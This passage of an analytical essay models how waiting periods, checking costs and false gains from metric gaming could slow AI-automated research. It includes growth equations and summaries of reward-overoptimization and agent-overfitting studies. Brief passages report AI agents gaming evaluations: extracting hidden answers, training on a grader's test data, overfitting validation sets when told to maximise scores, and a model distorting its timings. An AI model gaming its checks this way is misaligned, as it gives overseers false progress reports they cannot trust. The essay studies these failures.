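Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is this short because research continues in the meantime, so the company can use better methods when training starts.

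A waiting period before each new model can take part in AI research has a larger effect, because it recurs with every generation:

| Measure | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a similar test with the project's takeoff model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one on hold.

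Time spent waiting for a check should work the same way. If researchers can do other useful work while they wait for a second test, one late result hardly affects the forecast. If every new model needs two weeks of testing before it can help with research, the delay is likely to be weeks rather than years.

Checks that take compute away from research slow it more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping the compute used to improve AI capabilities at 15% of the total from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Greenblatt's exponent implies that cutting experiment compute from 64% to 15% would make research about half as fast. Repeated runs and other tests would have to use roughly three quarters of the research compute to have a comparable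 effect.

### What sceptics have proposed

The critics of these forecasts offer several numbers, but none of the numbers isolates metric gaming.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write AI 2027's timeline forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as its co-authors expected. Tripling the 21 months in the uplift formula would move the Automated Coder from May 2028 to December 2031, as would a doubling time of 15 months. But this factor covers commercial and practical obstacles. FutureSearch's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025) explains that a company might put more of its resources into consumer products than into speeding up its own research. At that time, FutureSearch thought only Anthropic was heavily focused on speeding up its research. OpenAI's extensive use of research agents in 2026 weakens this objection.

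*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* questions the very large multipliers in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. Its example divides AI research into 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at its old speed, and research as a whole can go at most 100 times as fast. By the same reasoning, the forecast's multipliers of 250x and 2,000x allow at most 0.4% and 0.05% of the work, respectively, to stay at its old speed.

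The 100x ceiling is an example, not an estimate, and the author gives no alternative date. The next table applies that ceiling and two lower ones to AI 2027's median figures for human-only time. It leaves out the 15% chance that the first gap does not exist, so the first row adds up to slightly more than the forecast's medians.

| Ceiling on the multiplier | Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | To superintelligent AI researcher | To artificial superintelligence | Total |
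|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 100x | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | 0.95 years | 1.7 years |
| 20x | 0.4 years | 0.95 years | 4.75 years | 6.1 years |
| 10x | 0.5 years | 1.9 years | 9.5 years | 11.9 years |

Halving every multiplier would also give a total of 1.7 years. A 20x ceiling, which applies if human checks take 5% of the original time, adds more than five years. Almost all of that added time comes after AI has surpassed the best human researchers. The longer totals are too pessimistic in that the forecast leaves out growth in compute, and companies would have much more compute after several years.

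In reply to the essay, Greenblatt argued that these ceilings cannot come from tasks AI is bad at. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as the best people at the job as a whole, and the forecast assumes it runs 30 times as fast in 30 times as many copies. Even a task that AI does only as well as a person would therefore go 30 times as fast. The essay's author largely accepted this, and the disagreement shifted to how long building such a system would take. Greenblatt thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high but its human-only times were somewhat too long, which together implied a somewhat slower takeoff.

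His reply also answers the worry about checking, but only if the company trusts the AI. A system that can do the best researcher's job can check results at least as well as that researcher. People would remain a bottleneck only if the company could not tell whether the system was that good, or suspected it of hiding false results. He comes closest to discussing gaming when he says that a company will struggle to improve AI at tasks whose results are hard to judge, but he gives no number for this.

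Another detailed critique examined how AI 2027's timeline models were built. One of the forecasters accepted some of its points and agreed to make several changes to the write-up. The critique's objections concern the modelling, so they don't give forecasters a rate of false gains to subtract.

The most specific number comes from *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), a response to the November forecasts. Tadepalli tests a serial labor acceleration of 7x, which he had earlier used to explain METR's findings. He calculates that a company with that speedup would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

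OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. Tadepalli estimates from the answers that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a labor acceleration of about 1.3x. With Greenblatt's exponents, the calculation for compute is

(1 / 0.7)^(0.45 / 0.55) = 1.34x

For staff, treating parallel labor as the square root of headcount gives (1 / 0.6)^0.5, or 1.29x. Tadepalli concludes that a labor acceleration of this size would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. The 1.3x is relative to GPT-5.2, so it excludes any uplift that model already provided.

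The reduction from 7x to 1.3x corrects for exaggerated self-reports. Tadepalli says he wrote his review of METR's report about five times as fast with AI, but that this figure applies to one burst of work, not his whole job. He does not include a separate term for false results.

He also proposes another cause for the acceleration at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. If a company had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend implied, then by Greenblatt's formula, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. Combining this with a labor acceleration of 1.3x gives about 1.4x, which matches METR's lower estimate but is well below 1.9x.

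Tadepalli's explanation would most affect forecasts that rely on a feedback loop, in which AI's own contribution speeds up the next round of research. If a company is improving its models faster because it has more experiment compute, a straight-line forecast still gives the same date as long as compute keeps growing at that rate.

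## Could the losses grow until automated research stops accelerating?

A constant Goodhart discount delays the forecast speedup but leaves the feedback loop behind it intact, whereas a discount that grows as AI systems improve could stop the loop from accelerating. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes a broad version of this argument, that a laboratory cut off from the rest of the economy could keep raising its AI systems' scores without getting near superintelligence.

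### Skills that need practice outside the laboratory

Reed starts by observing that AI systems become good at what they practise. Much of today's training takes place in purpose-built practice environments. Mechanize, a company that builds them, says each one takes an engineer a week and is meant to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed reasons that if practice in one area improved skills everywhere, companies would have shown better evidence of it by now.

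Practice requires data, and Reed thinks the right data do not exist for most jobs. The internet is full of advice on how to negotiate or run a company, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing either. Reed compares training on this advice to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example does not help a model if there are no examples. Code is the main exception, because the text programmers produce is the work itself.

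A laboratory could try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed gives two reasons to doubt that this would work. AI researchers would need real results to tell whether success in a simulation meant success in reality. Some information also does not exist until people act, such as which of two new products customers will prefer. Reed applies the first point to AI systems that learn on the job, because researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find the best learning method. He therefore expects broad superintelligence to require slow and expensive deployment across the economy, unless AI companies rebuild parts of that economy themselves.

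Reed cites METR's study of maintainers who rejected code that had passed a benchmark's tests as evidence that scores can mislead. He adds that companies can raise the score without raising the rate at which maintainers accept changes. METR's figures do not show this, because the acceptance rate rose along with the score.

Most of Reed's argument concerns AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, so it bears less on the narrower claim that AI research itself will speed up. A laboratory has its own supply of AI research problems, and it can run the code and train the models to see what works. Reed acknowledges that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding tools. His argument is therefore no reason to forecast a later date for the Automated Coder, and only a weak reason to forecast a later date for an AI system that does the whole research job.

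Waiting for outside results matters more in the later steps. The original AI 2027 takeoff forecast squeezed the last step, 95 years of human research, into about two months. If two of those 95 years are spent waiting for results from hospitals, factories or customers, and that wait can't be shortened, the step takes more than two years.

The two claims are still connected, because a company that wants its models to be good at medicine or management will often choose between training methods by benchmark score. If those scores stop reflecting real ability, the research that relied on them has produced false gains, even if every experiment ran correctly.

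### When a growing loss stops the acceleration

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes research with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of S = θ × E^a × S^(−b)

S is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much faster progress goes with more effort, and *b* is the rising difficulty that the AI Futures Model calls β. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows in proportion to S, which gives

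growth rate of S ∝ S^(a − b)

Progress accelerates if *r*, the ratio *a*/*b*, is above 1. Epoch AI warns that the equation leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it may overstate the case for an explosion.

Epoch AI does not include false gains, but they are easy to add. If a constant share of the measured progress is real, the growth rate is multiplied by that share. With half of it real, every doubling takes twice as long, but each one is still shorter than the last if *a* is larger than *b*. If the real share instead falls as software improves, in proportion to S^(−g), the growth rate becomes

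growth rate of S ∝ S^(a − b − g)

Progress now accelerates only if *a* is larger than b + g. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1, *g* must be below 0.2, so progress stops accelerating once the real share falls by more than about 13% per doubling of software efficiency. The next table uses these exponents and assumes that the first doubling takes a month if nearly all of the progress is real.

| Real share of measured progress | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings together | Real share at the end |
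|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 1 month | 0.3 months | 6 months | 100% |
| Always 50% | 2 months | 0.6 months | 12 months | 50% |
| Falls 5% per doubling | 1 month | 0.5 months | 7 months | 60% |
| Falls 13% per doubling | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months | 25% |
| Falls 20% per doubling | 1 month | 2.1 months | 15 months | 11% |

After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times as efficient. By then, a loss just large enough to cancel the acceleration would make three quarters of the measured progress false. The share that is real would also have to keep falling, because if it levels off anywhere above zero, progress starts accelerating again, though from a slower pace.

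Checking works slightly differently because it uses up research effort instead of making results false. If the share of effort left after checking falls as S^(−g), the growth rate is proportional to S^(a(1 − g) − b), so growth accelerates only if *g* is below 1 − 1/r. The next table compares the two limits.

| *a* and *b* | *r* | Largest fall per doubling in the real share of progress | Largest fall per doubling in the effort left after checking |
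|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1 | 1.2 | 13% | 11% |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% | 11% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 2 | 29% | 29% |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 2 | 19% | 29% |

A published value of *r* is therefore enough to calculate the limit for checking but not the limit for false gains. The rows with *a* below 1 may be more realistic, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort.

The values of *r* are very uncertain. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each update improves its play. These data give an *r* of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so progress would probably slow down even without false gains. Epoch AI measures research effort here by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, so the estimate already reflects much of the effort spent on checking. The higher estimates for other kinds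 of software rest on much less data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates on both sides of 1 for three areas of AI and calls the underlying measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect. If *b* is 1, one standard error in the chess estimate matters about as much as a real share that falls by 10% per doubling.

### What happens when a proxy is pushed too far

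Whether the real share falls depends on what happens when a stronger optimiser works on the same measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways in which optimising a metric can become useless or harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures the effect in language models.

Gao and colleagues studied *reward models*, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Companies use these predictions to train chatbots. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model's scores in place of human judgments. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, used the smaller models to select better answers or train a model to produce them, and scored the results with the large one.

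The true score first rose and then fell. When the researchers generated *n* answers and kept the one the small model rated highest, the true score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the one in the forecasting models). The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). At half that distance, it has already risen by three quarters of its maximum gain, and at twice that distance it is back where it started.

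The two constants correspond to the two kinds of loss in the growth equation. Random errors in the small model waste a constant share of the effort, which lowers α. The formula Gao and colleagues derive for this loss is the same as the one for an agent that picks the best of many noisy results. β mostly reflects a loss that grows as the search moves towards unusual answers, because the small model then has to score answers unlike any it was trained on. For example, it may have learned to reward longer answers and continue to do so when extra length no longer helps.

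Several results suggest that the growing loss is manageable. Keeping the best of 60,000 answers instead of 1,000 increases *d* by only 30%, so much more search adds little pressure. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Using a language model with five times as many parameters barely widened the gap between the predicted and true scores. Regularly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback should also reduce the growing loss, though not the constant one.

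But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model, and neither could deliberately manipulate its score. They warned that the curves might break down for models that could. Agents have since extracted hidden answers and trained on a grader's test data, so the reassuring result about larger models may not apply to these agents.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described methods that train directly on people's preferences. The paper used GPT-4's judgments to approximate the true quality of responses.

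Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of feedback to the picture. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the optimisation effort, equal to *d* squared. Once K exceeds log M, more effort doesn't improve the results and may worsen them. An optimiser can reliably find the best of a million options only if it has information about a correspondingly large number of them. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

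This is the closest thing to a mathematical version of Reed's claim that progress will be "bottlenecked on signal". Doubling the achievable improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. However, the formula describes selection from a fixed range of answers, and a researcher who learns from an experiment can come up with options outside that range. A laboratory can also get more feedback about training methods by running more experiments, but it cannot get more feedback from patients or voters that way.

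### Do research agents lose more as they search longer?

Experiments with research agents in 2026 give mixed evidence. The most reassuring ones used careful evaluation. Earlier agents in machine-learning competitions had seemed to overfit as they worked longer. Their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had chosen their final entries by the true test score instead of their own validation score. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) hid the validation answers from their agent, scored every entry on the same data and kept a separate set for choosing the final entry.

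With these changes, the agent kept improving. Its average entry beat 81.5% of the human competitors' entries after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation, had caused the earlier decline. However, the protection took away a fifth of the data the agent could otherwise have trained on.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested for false gains. One agent used a validation set to search for a good model. Another AI model summarised the winning method in a few words, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. A real improvement should survive this test and a false one should not, because a short summary can't record the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

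Across eight datasets, summaries of 32 tokens (short pieces of text) were enough to reproduce most of the performance. For a small language model with about 30 non-standard design choices, 16 tokens were enough, and the results became much worse only at 8. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score no matter what, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The fresh agents could not reproduce these advantages.

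In another test, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, which puts a calculable limit on how much they can overfit. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 attempts, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 points for the seventh. By the same formula, 50,000 attempts would raise the margin for the seventh record to 8 points, and about three times as much validation data would bring it back to 4.7. Ordinary overfitting therefore grows slowly even when agents search a thousand times as much, as long as they cannot see the validation data.

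*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested methods that automatically improve the software around an AI agent. One of them, GEPA, achieved strong gains on the first set of tasks, but these helped little or did harm when new tasks arrived. *VeRO* (2026) gave an agent between 2 and 32 evaluations to improve another agent. The size of this budget affected held-out scores on three tool-use tasks but not on two reasoning tasks. The paper attributes the flat results to the limited ability of the agent being improved, so a lack of progress does not always indicate overfitting.

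Errors can also survive from one improvement to the next. In *EnvOpt* (2026), a research agent improved the tools that other agents use. In its first step, the agent introduced a faulty rule for splitting database commands at semicolons, and the fault went unnoticed until the fifth. Such flaws do not necessarily make the real share fall. If an agent introduces one hidden flaw every ten steps and each lasts four steps, an average of 0.4 are present at any time, however long the work continues. The loss grows only if flaws become more common, more harmful or harder to find.

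None of these experiments measures *g*, because none tracks the share of gains that are real across successive improvements in AI software. Public rankings cannot measure it either. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that a higher score can come from a better search or from weaknesses in the evaluator, and that a leaderboard does not show which. A company could measure *g* by replicating a random sample of its agents' results after each generation of models. At the 13% threshold, the share of gains that are real would halve in five doublings, which even a fairly small sample could detect.

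### Fast progress without an explosion

Greenblatt argues that full automation of AI research would greatly speed up progress even if the pace did not keep increasing. He cites a run of the AI Futures Model that narrowly misses a software intelligence explosion but still shows a little over two years of AI progress in the first year after full automation. He suspects the model somewhat underestimates such speedups, but he also expects compute growth to have slowed by then, which would lower the baseline pace that automation multiplies.

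A commenter on Greenblatt's argument offered a simple model in which compute keeps growing, labor and compute count equally in research, and *r* is 4/3. In this model, full automation makes software progress 4.5 times as fast in the long run. If software and hardware contribute equally to AI progress, overall progress is 2.75 times as fast.

The model can be extended to include a falling real share. With *r* at 4/3, the growing difficulty of research has an exponent of 0.75, while AI labor pushes back with an exponent of 0.5. The difference of 0.25 holds back long-run growth, and a falling real share adds *g* to it:

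speedup of software progress = 1.125 / (0.25 + g)

| Fall in the real share per doubling | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5x | 2.75x |
| 7% | 3.2x | 2.1x |
| 13% | 2.5x | 1.75x |
| 45% | 1x | 1x |

Growing losses therefore weaken Greenblatt's conclusion but do not overturn it. A decline of 13% per doubling removes more than half of the additional speed, but removing all of it would take a decline of about 45% per doubling. A constant false share would not change these long-run rates.

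Another commenter doubted that full automation would bring any speedup. Today's models acquire deep skills mainly when a company trains a new version, so an automated researcher that thinks fast might still have to wait months to learn something fundamentally new. Greenblatt replied that AI able to automate everything within the current approach would probably also be reasonably good at finding significant advances. The objection doesn't depend on false gains, but the wait between versions would make them more harmful, because a model that learned the wrong lesson would keep it until the next version.

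### Can companies collect the missing data quickly?

Greenblatt also responds to Reed's worry about data, guessing that companies could collect what they need fairly easily by deploying AI systems to learn in many places at once and by using simulations as much as possible. Where a system remained weak, it could often compensate by spending more time and effort or by using abilities that people lack.

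This reply accepts much of Reed's premise, since the AI would still have to leave the laboratory, but disputes how long that takes. The answer depends on the job. If 10,000 copies of an AI system each handle a one-week sales project, the company collects almost 200 years of experience in a week. But if a project takes a year to succeed or fail, the first results arrive after a year, however many copies are at work.

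Companies also need customers willing to share their data, and they may need permission to let AI systems make mistakes in fields such as medicine. Greenblatt's reply seems stronger for work with quick, visible results, but Reed's argument still implies a long delay for work whose results take years, unless AI systems can learn to predict the final outcome from early signs. Those early signs would then become a new proxy that could fail in the same way as a benchmark.

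### Measures that are harder to game

AI researchers can use other measures besides task benchmarks. *Training loss* measures how badly a model predicts text, and a company can calculate it on text that its agents have never seen. A company can check a claimed improvement in hardware efficiency by rerunning the same job and comparing the time and cost. If false gains are rare on such measures, the core of the feedback loop might be safe from the losses that Reed describes.

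The language-model experiment by Bertran and colleagues supports this, because most of the improvement in loss remained after the work was condensed into a very short summary. Agents can still distort these measures, as Claude Mythos Preview did with its timings, but a company can catch such problems by controlling the clock and repeating the run.

A bigger weakness is that these measures cover only part of AI progress. Forethought considers new capabilities much more important than efficiency gains, and much harder to measure. OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT by training it to hold useful conversations and adding a simple interface. Neither a loss curve nor a hardware bill would show how much progress that was. A model can also get better at predicting text without becoming more useful to its users.

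Reliable measures would help even if they covered only part of the work. Suppose half of the progress comes from work with reliable measures, and the real share of the other half falls by 20% per doubling. With *a* at 1.2 and *b* at 1, the tenth doubling then takes about half a month, compared with 2.1 months if the real share of all the work fell at that rate. The real share of the total can never drop below half, so progress continues to accelerate. This holds only while the mix of work stays the same. If agents use up the easily measured improvements first, more of the remaining work will depend on measures they can game.

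### False gains in human research

People also overfit, make mistakes and publish results that nobody can reproduce, so only the losses that AI adds count toward the discount. If 10% of human results and 20% of AI results are false, replacing people with AI reduces the share of true results from 90% to 80%, a loss of about 11%, not 20%.

The same applies to the growth equation. Estimates of *r* come from periods when people did almost all the research. If the share of human results that were real was already falling as software improved, the estimates of *b* may include that decline, provided that the measure of software progress excluded the false gains. In that case, a decline among AI researchers would add to *g* only if it were faster than the one among human researchers.

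In machine learning, however, overfitting may take little away from measured progress. Bertran and colleagues recount that most improvements on public benchmarks held up when others built new test sets, even though researchers had tuned their methods on the same benchmarks for years, which in theory should have produced a lot of overfitting. They suggest that successful methods usually combine a few familiar choices, which leaves little room for fitting the quirks of one benchmark. Their agents behaved much the same way under neutral instructions.

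This evidence covers only overfitting to benchmarks, not bugs, unfair comparisons or claims that nobody tried to replicate, which may be more common in human research. To measure the additional loss from using agents, a company could give the same open-ended projects to people and agents, then have an independent team replicate both sets of results. The experiments described here replicated or retested only the agents' work, so they cannot show what share of the false results people would have produced anyway.
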